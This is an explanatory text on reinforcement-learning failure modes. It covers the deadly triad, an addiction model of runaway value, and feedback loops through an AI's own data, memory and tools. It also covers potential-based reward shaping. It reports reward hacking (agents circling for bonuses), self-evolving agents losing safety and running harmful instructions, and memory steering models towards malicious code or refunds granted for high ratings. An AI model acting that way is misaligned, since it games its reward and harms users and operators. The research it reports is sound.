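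- Off-policy data means experience whose pattern differs from what the policy under evaluation would produce. If that policy stays in the second state for a while, each step there multiplies w by 0.96, and two such steps outweigh one update of the first state. Updating only the first state leaves these corrections out.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that deep Q-learning combines all three, because it trains a neural network on bootstrapped targets using stored experience from earlier policies. Yet DQN works on many games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) tested when the combination does harm. They trained variants of DQN in 336 configurations on 57 Atari games, three times each. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 and any larger estimate had to be wrong.

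The estimates never grew without limit, but 61 per cent of runs with ordinary Q-learning produced impossible values. Estimates often rose above a million and later fell back below 100. Runs with impossible values also tended to score worse. The table shows how three changes affected ordinary Q-learning.

| Change | Runs with impossible values, before and after |
|---|---|
| Ten real rewards before the estimate, instead of one | 94% → 21% |
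| Larger network | 53% → 67% |
| Replay that favours experiences with large prediction errors | 52% → 77% |

The researchers had expected a larger network to keep states apart better, much as storing each state's value separately would. Instead, larger networks produced more impossible values under ordinary Q-learning, but they also got the best scores. A designer who looked only at stability would therefore have chosen a network that scored worse.

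One remedy, shown in the first row of the table, is to build the target from several real rewards followed by an estimate. This reduces bootstrapping because after n steps the estimate has a weight of only γⁿ, but the additional rewards add noise. A target network also helps because an update can't immediately move its own target. The two-state example still diverges with one, but more slowly. Double Q-learning combined with a target network cut the share of runs with impossible values to about 10 per cent, which suggests that overestimation and the triad make each other worse.

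Collecting fresh data with the current policy removes the third ingredient, but the agent then has to discard most of its past experience. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that with such data, basic bootstrapping is guaranteed to converge if the value function is a weighted sum of fixed features. It says the underlying problem is that bootstrapping methods typically don't minimize any fixed objective. Each update changes the measure of error, so progress can't be checked against a single measure as it can in ordinary training.

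### A reward that prediction cannot cancel

In normal value learning, a reward stops driving changes once the agent predicts it. The learning signal is the prediction error (the target minus the current estimate), which falls to zero as the estimate becomes accurate. Neuroscientist A. David Redish's *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004) models drug addiction as a case in which this error does not fall to zero.

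Many neuroscientists believe that dopamine carries a prediction error, and drugs such as cocaine raise dopamine levels directly. Redish modelled the drug's effect as a part of the error that no prediction can cancel. Suppose this part is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1. Each dose then raises the value of the state that led to it by at least 0.05, however high the value already is, so a thousand doses raise it by at least 50. An ordinary reward of any size would have stopped raising the value long before then.

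An engineer could build the same fault into an agent with a rule that keeps the prediction error above a positive minimum whenever a certain event occurs. The value would then keep rising for as long as the agent kept returning to that event, even though the update rule worked as written. Adding a bonus to the error would not have this effect. It is equivalent to adding the bonus to the reward, so the value would rise only until it cancelled the bonus.

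In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) tried to reproduce addiction in the game of Snake. The player steers a snake around a grid, and the game ends if the snake hits a wall or itself. Eating a seed earned 20 points and lengthened the snake by one cell. A second item, the "drug", earned k times as many points but lengthened the snake by u cells, which made it harder to survive later. The grid was 8 by 8 cells, and the snake started 4 cells long. The agent used tabular Q-learning with a discount factor γ of 0.9.

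The experiment had three conditions. In the baseline, the drug had no effect (k = u = 0). In the second condition k was 1.5 and u was 4, and in the third k was 6 and u was 8. Training was repeated 20 times per condition, for up to 22,000 iterations, and was followed by 100 tests. The baseline agents scored highest. Agents in both drug conditions levelled off at lower scores and ate slightly more drugs than seeds, though the difference was not significant. Agents with the stronger drug outscored those with the weaker one.

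These results are weak evidence of addiction. The value function can learn to predict the drug's reward, so the experiment lacks the central feature of Redish's model. The drug also lengthens the snake, which alone could lower the scores, and no condition had a drug that lengthened the snake without giving a reward. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents may have got stuck in a mediocre policy that better exploration would fix.

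The score also differs from what the agent learned to maximize. It counts all points equally, but with γ at 0.9 the agent gives much less weight to later ones. An agent that takes 120 points now and accepts a cramped grid later may be following its discounted objective correctly.

The experiment doesn't test the paper's mathematical condition either. Behzadan and his co-authors derived that addiction is certain to emerge if (k − 1)/γ exceeds the number of cells that the snake doesn't occupy at the start, which is 60 here. They describe k = 6 as meeting this condition, but (k − 1)/γ is then only 5.6. k would have to be above 55, and a second condition requires u to be larger than k, so a single drug would make the snake long enough to almost fill the grid.

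### Mental disorders as a model for faults in agents

The Snake experiments were a first test of a broader programme. In *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) argue that advanced AI systems, like human minds, will be too complex for engineers to analyze part by part. They propose to view harmful behaviour as a psychological disorder, and to model how it arises, catalogue its symptoms for diagnosis, and develop treatments.

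To diagnose a fault, researchers would look for statistical deviations in an agent's behaviour and inspect its internal states, much as doctors use brain scans. To treat it, they would either retrain the agent in controlled situations, as in behavioural therapy, or manipulate its reward signal, which is closer to medication. Behzadan and colleagues warn that treatment can have side effects. For example, deleting harmful experiences from an agent's memory might produce worse behaviour than the original fault.

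The comparison with addiction is most useful when it carries a precise mechanism from one field to the other. With Redish's model, an engineer knows which term to look for in the update rule, and the model predicts that the value will rise with every dose. A diagnostic label alone is much less useful. An agent that keeps returning to a harmful source of reward may have an error term that can't be cancelled, a low discount rate or too little exploration. All three would look like addiction from outside, but each needs a different repair.

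The category is also very broad. Behzadan and his co-authors count any behaviour that harms the agent, its environment or society as a disorder, which would include flawlessly pursuing a wrongly specified goal. Distress, one of the standard signs of a disorder in people, has no agreed measure in a machine. Unlike psychiatrists, engineers can test a proposed cause directly by copying an agent, changing one setting and running both versions side by side.

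### Loss of plasticity

Long training can also make a network worse at learning, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. The network may still perform old tasks but learns new ones slowly or badly. This differs from forgetting, in which a network loses old skills.

This can happen when a network's units output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. If training changes a unit's weights so much that its input is negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero. Standard training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so the unit's incoming weights stop changing and it keeps outputting zero. As more units get stuck this way, the network has fewer left that can learn.

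Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that standard deep-learning methods gradually lost plasticity over long sequences of tasks, until they learned no better than a shallow network. They found this effect in both image classification and reinforcement learning. They preserved the ability to learn by using continual backpropagation, which repeatedly resets a small fraction of the least-used units to random values.

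Value learning is especially exposed because bootstrapping changes the targets each time the agent's estimates improve. Even if the robot's building never changes, one long task can therefore act like a sequence of different ones. Resetting units also carries a risk, since a unit that the network rarely uses may still matter in a rare situation.

### Which problems language models inherit

Developers training language models with reinforcement learning have often used proximal policy optimization, which learns a value function alongside the policy. This value function estimates the average return of the current policy, so the update takes no maximum over actions, and the bias towards the largest estimate doesn't arise in the same way. The data also come from a recent version of the policy, so they are less off-policy, which weakens the third ingredient of the triad. An inaccurate value function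 can still cause training to reinforce the wrong parts of an answer.

Some newer methods, such as group-relative policy optimization, learn no value function and instead compare several answers to the same prompt. With no value estimates to bootstrap from or inflate, they avoid both the divergence in the two-state example and Redish's runaway value, but a faulty reward can still distort the policy.

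Picking the highest of several noisy scores still produces overestimates. If a scoring model rates ten equally good answers with independent standard normal errors, the top score is again too high by 1.54 on average, and training on the top answer rewards whatever caused the error. Without bootstrapping, this error doesn't pass from one value estimate to the next, but the policy can still learn to produce more answers that the scoring model overrates. Loss of plasticity can also remain, since it arises in the network and doesn't require a value function.

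## Learning from data the agent has produced

When an agent learns values, its errors circulate through a feedback loop inside the agent. A second feedback loop runs through its training data. The policy chooses actions, the actions determine what the agent records, and the records train the next policy.

Suppose two corridors lead to the mail room, and the delivery robot normally takes 40 seconds by either. On its first trip down the east corridor, a cleaning trolley holds it up and it takes 90 seconds. On its next trip it tries the west corridor, records 40 seconds, and goes west from then on. Its estimate for the east corridor therefore stays too high, even though every time it records is accurate.

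The robot in this example only chooses which part of the building it records. A language model can also write the records itself, as when a developer trains it on its own answers or an agent saves notes on its work for later use. Researchers use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that a learner causes in its own later inputs.

### Predictive policing as an urn

Predictive-policing software uses past crime records to recommend where to send officers. The officers discover crimes where they patrol, and those discoveries become new records. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated PredPol, one such commercial program, with drug-crime data from Oakland and found that it kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explained the result with a simple mathematical model.

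The model is an urn in which red balls stand for crime records from region A and black balls for records from region B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching region, and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the system's estimate of region A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes there.

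Suppose first that the two regions have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the first discovery is in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and the next discovery has a two-thirds chance of being in A. After two discoveries, the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls. If the officer had chosen by tossing a coin each day, an even split would have been twice as likely as either of the other two outcomes.

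In the long run, every share of red balls from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. For other starting numbers of red and other balls, the final share follows a beta distribution that depends only on those numbers. The crime rate does not affect the final share, so the system never learns that the regions are alike.

A longer history makes the final share more predictable, but no more accurate. Two of the Oakland regions in the study had 609 and 379 past incidents. If their true crime rates were equal, the first region's correct share would be 50 per cent, but an urn that started with those numbers of balls would usually settle within about 3 points of 62 per cent.

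The outcome is more extreme when crime rates are unequal. Ensign and colleagues prove that if an officer discovers crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B, the share of patrols that go to B approaches 100 per cent with certainty. Their goal was to match patrols to crime, which would give B 52.4 per cent. B does receive 52.4 per cent of the new balls when the urn is evenly split, but that raises its share of the urn, so it receives more visits. B's share of new balls is always slightly larger than its share of the urn (90.8 per cent when it holds 90 per cent, for example), so its share of the urn keeps rising.

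The proof concerns the limit, which can take a long time to approach. If an urn started with 50 balls of each colour and followed its average path, B's share would not reach two thirds until the urn held about 150,000 balls. A larger difference in crime rates speeds this up. Forgetting old records does too, because each new record then has more influence.

Ensign and colleagues simulated an urn with both features. They estimated 3.69 drug incidents a day in one Oakland region and 2.82 in another, and gave every ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn converged on sending every patrol to the first region, although that region had only 56.7 per cent of the estimated incidents.

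Residents' reports weaken the loop because they come in even from places with no patrols. If reports and discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the first region about 60 per cent of patrols. That is a small error, but the calculation assumes that reports reflect the true crime rate in both regions and that patrols do not influence them.

### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding records in proportion to how often the police visit a region. After each discovery, the police draw a second ball and add the new record only if the two balls differ in colour.

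Suppose both regions have a crime rate of 10 per cent, but 90 per cent of patrols go to A. In 1,000 days the officer discovers 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The rule drops 90 per cent of A's records and 10 per cent of B's, which leaves about 9 from each. The remaining data correctly show equal crime rates, but 82 of the 100 records have been discarded.

A designer can avoid discarding data by weighting each record by the inverse of the probability of a visit, a method that survey statisticians have used since 1952. A's 90 records then count as 100, and B's 10 records also count as 100. But one chance discovery in B counts nine times as much as one in A, so the estimate for B is noisier.

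Both corrections require a log of what the system found in each place and how likely it was to look there. Neither can help where that probability is zero. The delivery robot has no recent records of the east corridor to reweight, so it has to explore the corridor on some trips.

The correction filters the incoming records, so it requires no change to the prediction software. In 300 simulated years of PredPol, the program's patrol rates varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the correct ones. With the filter, the rates were still noisy but varied around the correct ones. These tests again assume that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If officers record a larger share of the crime in one region than in the other, the corrected data will contain the same distortion.

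### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a loop in which an unwanted pattern came from the model's own writing. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its metaphors asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

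Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated in responses that used Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, called for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as any other response.

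The prompt explained part of this. To explain the rest, OpenAI looked at the reinforcement learning that had taught the model to follow personality instructions. It compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited.

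That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the habit also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked both cases during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in each. The company describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive tic.
3. The tic appears more often in the model's rollouts.
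4. Developers use rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.
5. The model produces the tic even more readily.

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data of the next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI measured the rise in mentions of creatures, their concentration in Nerdy responses, the reward's bias towards them, the parallel rise without the Nerdy prompt, and the presence of creatures in the fine-tuning data. It wrote that the evidence "suggests" Nerdy training caused the spread to other responses. Mentions would also rise in parallel if some other part of training favoured creatures with and without the prompt. OpenAI doesn't say how many fine-tuning examples were affected, so it is also unclear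 how much of the spread came from reused answers and how much from the parameters the model shares across all its responses. Two training runs that differed only in the Nerdy reward could separate these causes, but they would be expensive at this scale.

Rewarding a rare tic can make it common when each new model trains on the previous model's answers. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains the tic, and each new model reproduces it at the rate found in its training data. If developers reuse answers without favoring any, the rate stays at about one in a thousand. If a scoring rule makes an answer with the tic twice as likely to enter the data, about half of all answers contain it after ten rounds. Each round at most doubles the rate, so no single round would look dramatic.

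OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt.

Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the company added an instruction to suppress it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which bans mentioning the known tic words and all other animals and creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Such an instruction is quick to add, but it leaves the learned tendency in place. The filter, which relies on a list of banned words, can also remove useful examples,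 such as the legitimate mentions of frogs.

The goblins did little harm, unlike the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in 2025, and they were easy to count. A tendency to sound slightly too certain could spread the same way, but searching for a single word would not find it.

### Models that set their own exercises

Some systems generate the exercises as well as the answers. In Absolute-Zero, a language model alternates between proposing coding tasks and solving them, and trains on the results. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models remained safe. They use the term "misevolution" for cases where an agent's efforts to improve itself lead to unintended and harmful results.

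Every Absolute-Zero model tested became less safe after training on tasks it had generated itself. In a run of 200 training steps, with a test every ten steps, safety declined gradually. Safety fell even when the generated tasks contained nothing harmful. This may be because the training rewarded solving problems and did nothing to maintain the habit of refusing dangerous ones.

The researchers tried to repair one model with a short round of safety training afterwards. This raised its share of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level, and required more computation.

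The loss of safety was sharper in SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer and builds its own curriculum from its recent failures. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided.

### Loops through the context

An agent's output can also return to it without any training. A language-model agent works from its context, the text that the model receives before each step, which holds the instructions, the goal and a transcript of what has happened so far. If C(t) is the context at step t, a(t) the action and o(t) the result, the next context is

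C(t+1) = C(t) followed by a(t) and o(t)

When an action fails, almost every agent framework copies the exact text of the failed call into the transcript, followed by the error message. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines this design. Capable models generally use the error message to avoid the mistake, but agents built on small models tend to repeat the failed call. A likely reason is that language models often continue patterns in their input, and the failed call gives them a pattern to copy. Each repetition then adds another copy to the transcript. A framework could replace the failed call with a short description of what went wrong, but the agent might need the exact text to correct the call.

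An agent's output can also return to its context through the outside world. Suppose a customer-service agent posts a wrong answer on a company's forum and a customer later paraphrases it there. When another customer asks the same question, the agent searches the forum and finds two posts that agree. It cannot tell that both came from its own mistake, so its next answer may be more confident. This happens without any change to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Labelling the agent's posts would help it discount the original answer, but would not help with the customer's paraphrase.

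Some experimental agents combine a growing context with continual training. In *No Time Like the Present* (2026), an agent updates part of its model during a task, using the text of the task so far. This helps while the agent keeps discovering new things. If it gets stuck, later updates mostly reinforce the same actions and reasoning again, which makes it harder for the agent to try something else. The proposed remedy, aTTT, gives repeated text less weight in the updates. Repetition is easy to measure, but it is only a rough sign of being stuck, since an agent that monitors a gauge, for example, has good reason to repeat itself.

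### Memories of success

An agent's context usually lasts only as long as its task, so many agents also keep an external memory of past runs and retrieve the most similar ones when they start a new task. A bad run in memory can therefore make a later run worse, and the agent may then store that run too.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) measures this effect in a driving agent called AgentDriver. The researchers compared several ways of managing its memory with versions that stored the correct drive instead of the agent's own. A gap in performance appeared immediately. When the researchers added errors to the initial memory, performance fell rapidly within 500 runs, even if the agent stored nothing new. Storing only good runs and deleting bad ones reduces the problem, but some errors get through even when people inspect the runs.

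Learning from runs that look successful can be harmful too. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and store summaries of the strategies that had worked in its memory. They then asked it for malicious code. It refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without this memory and 54.4 per cent with it. The share of requests that produced working malicious code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

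In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a memory of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request for which the highest-rated kind of action was wrong. In one case, a medical agent whose past reassurances had been rated highly told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the harmful action in more than 60 per cent of cases, and never did so without the memory. The researchers designed the memories to make the wrong action attractive, so the results show how easily a misleading memory can steer a model, but give little indication of how often one would arise in practice.

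They also let an agent's memory develop over 100 simulated customer conversations, testing the agent on ten requests every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. A designer could have noticed the gradual decline in the self-trained models, but a test at round 50 would have given no warning of this change, which a single stored event was enough to cause. The exact timing is unreliable, though, because it comes from one simulated history and only ten test requests.

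The researchers' simplest remedy was to instruct agents to treat memories as references and decide independently. This raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent and lowered the average rate of harmful choices in the 40 cases from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. The remedy takes just one extra sentence in the prompt, but it recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals.

### A replication with a control for length

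Memory also makes the prompt longer, and long prompts can weaken a model's attention to its safety instructions. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents gather experience only from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful ones. With a fixed memory, the success rate of harmful requests rose by between 1.8 and 14 percentage points for all seven models on all three benchmarks.

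They then let the memory grow as the agents worked, and compared it with extra system instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded for three of the models.

| Model and setting | No memory | With memory | Extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, web | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, web | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, web | 48.0 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
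| GPT-4o, household | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, household | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, household | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |

The extra length made little difference, so the content of the memories was responsible. Zhao and colleagues read cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the memories described how to carry out a task but not when to stop. For example, instructions for lighting a stove are harmless alone but can help with a request to start a fire. Retrieving more memories at once made GPT-4o less safe, and none of the models returned to its original level of safety as the memory grew.

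The agent had been safe earlier partly because it was incompetent. In the household tests, 18 to 39 per cent of the changes occurred mainly because the agent learned from its memory to format commands correctly. In these cases, it had previously failed to do harm because its commands did not run. A designer who mistakes such failures for caution will overestimate how safe the agent originally was.

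The researchers also added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the memory. When the memory included the agent's refusals, the success rate of harmful requests rose much less, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. The refusals made the agent more likely to refuse requests in general, just as the earlier memory had made it more likely to act on them.

### Tools that outlive their first task

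Agents can also save programs they have written and reuse them. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive into a folder. The second called for the same tool in a riskier situation, such as when the archive contains a file path that leads outside the folder.

On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases. In 34.5 per cent of cases the tool was flawed, and in 31 per cent the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. Scanning each new tool for flaws would therefore miss almost half of the unsafe cases. The figures do not show how much harm came from reusing the tool, because an agent that wrote new code for the second task might have made some of the same mistakes.

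A tool that an agent writes for one task may not suit a later one. One agent wrote a program to remove a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer records. It later used the program on medical records, where the program left in ages and postal codes that can identify a patient. Shao and colleagues propose scanning each tool before the agent stores it and having another model check it again at each use, but they did not test this. The check at each use would also take up some of the time that reuse saves.

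*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes memory and tool misevolution in its risk tests. It points out that as a tool library grows, an agent may repeatedly call a flawed early tool in sensitive settings.

### Keeping the runs and discarding the rules

Many agents condense their past runs into general rules, which are shorter and easier to apply. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a wrong rule can come back after being deleted. Suppose the delivery robot stores the rule "always go west". Because it follows the rule, its new runs all go west, and most of them succeed. If an engineer then deletes the rule, the robot may write it again the next time it condenses its runs.

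Their alternative, Anti-Persistence, stores runs and their outcomes but no rules. For each task, the agent retrieves relevant runs and either uses them directly or writes guidance that it discards afterwards. The table compares Anti-Persistence with a version that stored the guidance for later tasks. It gives the percentage of new tasks completed in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

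| Model and task | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0 | 47.3 |

Although Anti-Persistence writes any guidance anew each time, it used the fewest model calls on average of the four memory designs compared, across nine combinations of model and task. It often skipped the guidance altogether, and in some settings its agents finished in fewer steps. It also had the highest average success rate, at 59.9 per cent, against 53.5 for storing runs alone and 49.3 for storing both runs and rules.

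These results are good evidence against storing rules by default, but weaker evidence for the loop that Wang and colleagues propose. Guidance written for the current task may fit it better than an old rule, even if no error ever returns. Their direct evidence for the loop is a statistical association between earlier and later rules, which could also arise because similar tasks lead to similar rules.

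Anti-Persistence also leaves part of the loop in place, because temporary guidance shapes the run and the run stays in memory. To trace such influences in agents that do store rules, Wang and colleagues label each run with the rules that were in the agent's context, and keep the label after deleting the rule. An engineer who finds a bad rule could use these labels to find the runs it may have affected. A label shows only that the rule was in the agent's context, so removing every run labelled with it would also discard some that the rule never influenced.

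## Frequent rewards and extra terms in the training objective

A feedback loop through the training data spreads whatever the reward favours, and the reward usually combines several terms. Designers may add a bonus to speed up learning, a rating from users, a correction for answer length or a penalty for changing too much. The agent learns from the total, so a term added for one purpose can change unrelated behaviour.

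### Small rewards that add up

Small, frequent rewards can outweigh a large one, as with the delivery robot that circles forever to collect its reward for smooth driving. Suppose the robot instead earns 0.1 for every step it stays clear of the walls and 5 for a delivery, which ends its run. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, collecting the bonus forever is worth 10, while driving straight to a door 20 steps away is worth only about 6, including the bonuses on the way.

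If b is the bonus per step and G the reward for finishing, a robot at the door gets more discounted reward by driving on than by delivering whenever b/(1 − γ) is larger than G. Here that means γ above 0.98. With γ at 0.9, an endless stream of bonuses is worth only 1, so the robot delivers. A designer who raises γ to make the robot plan further ahead can therefore cause it to pursue the bonus instead of delivering, even though the reward hasn't changed. A time limit can hide the problem. Fifty steps of bonuses are worth only about 4, which is less than G, so the robot may deliver reliably until someone lengthens the runs.

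*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a well-known early case, in which an agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent learned with Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that bases its target on the action the agent actually takes next. In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the side of each circle where it approached the goal and losing none on the other.

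OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a similar agent that went in circles in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. OpenAI thought a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have prevented this.

Giving a bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can still change which route an agent prefers. If the delivery robot earns a bonus the first time it passes the lift, it may detour past the lift even when the parcel is for the room next door.

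### A shaping reward that cancels out

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates both the problem and a remedy with four positions in a row. Each move from one position to the next has a reward of −1, and the last position leads to a goal with a reward of 100. If a designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back still earns −1, so each trip forward and back earns 1. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth for long enough collects more than the reward for the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move back, the round trip earns −2, as it did before the bonus.

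Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell generalized this remedy in 1999. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that expresses how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Write Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃ for the potentials of the states along a path of three steps. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

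Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so it cancels. After T steps, only γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀ remains. If the potential is zero wherever a run ends, the total is −Φ₀, which depends on where the agent started but not on its route.

For example, let the potential be minus the number of steps to the mail room, and let γ be 0.9. Starting three steps away, the robot gets shaping rewards of 1.2, 1.1 and 1 on the direct route, and their discounted sum is 3. If it turns back after its first step and then sets out again, the rewards are 1.2, −0.7, 1.2, 1.1 and 1. Their discounted sum is also 3, so the detour earns the robot no extra shaping reward.

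By the theorem, a policy is optimal with the shaping reward exactly when it is optimal without it. Shaping lowers the optimal value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Klassen adds that action values shift by this amount under any policy, so near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal. No other form of shaping offers this guarantee unless the designer knows more about how the environment works.

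### What the theorem leaves open

If a run ends in a state whose potential is not zero, the cancellation leaves the term γᵀΦ_T. Training runs often end at a time limit, wherever the agent is, and an agent that stops in a promising state then keeps shaping reward that would otherwise have been cancelled. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that setting the final potential to zero restores the guarantee but has a drawback. In a task that rewards only the goal, every run that misses the goal then has the same return, however close it came. The shaping method in that paper does not set the final potential to zero.

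The guarantee also covers only which policy is best, not how quickly the agent finds it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that uses the potentials as its initial value estimates. An agent's initial estimates can therefore help or spoil the shaping.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the success of shaping can depend on the agent's initial value estimates, even with the ideal potential, which is the true optimal value of each state. With this potential, the shaped reward is zero for every best action and negative for every other. In a 25-by-25 grid, Q-learning still failed to converge within 100,000 steps when its initial estimates were all 1 or all −1. Starting at 1,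 the agent has to try every action before the best one stands out, while starting at −1, it may settle on a poor action because it tried that one first. An initial estimate of 0.01 worked well. The paper proposes adding a constant to the potential instead of tuning the initial estimates, but the constant can make the final step of a run look much too good or too bad.

The theorem also does not guarantee how the agent will behave while it is learning. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) describes experiments in which agents were trained to cross a small grid to a goal, in some tasks through a gap in a line of lava. The agents saw only a square of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells. The potential was −1 at the start and rose to 0 at the goal. It was also 0 in the lava, because the theorem requires a potential of zero at the end of every run.

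Halfway to the goal, where the straight-line potential is −0.5, stepping into lava therefore earned a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Dying is still never the best policy, because a fatal run and a successful one have the same discounted sum of shaping rewards, and only the successful run earns the real reward. But an untrained agent has not yet learned this, and with the straight-line potential, agents died in lava more than twice as often early in training. These deaths do little harm in a simulator, but a robot learning in a real building would damage itself or something else.

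The straight-line potential did not speed up learning either, but a potential based on the shortest walkable path did, at both view sizes in the lava task. For comparison, Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained 20 agents with a reward for progress and no penalty for retreat, as in the first bicycle experiments. Moving back and forth between two cells forever was then worth about 2, comparable to reaching the goal, and none of the agents learned the task.

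In a task without lava, some agents with the smaller view and the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, for reasons that remain unexplained. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a small reward hidden in the formula. When an agent stands still, F equals (γ − 1)Φ(s), which is positive if the potential is negative. With γ at 0.99, an agent at the starting distance earns 0.01 per step for doing nothing, or 3.24 over a full run of 324 steps. Discounting cancels the advantage over a whole run, but the learning algorithm also uses rewards over shorter stretches. When the researchers shifted the potential so that standing still gave a negative reward, some agents still got stuck, so the hidden reward can't be the whole explanation.

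*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when several agents learn together, the theorem preserves their equilibria, the combinations of policies from which no single agent gains by deviating. The theorem does not select a good equilibrium, and it also preserves any flaws in the original reward.

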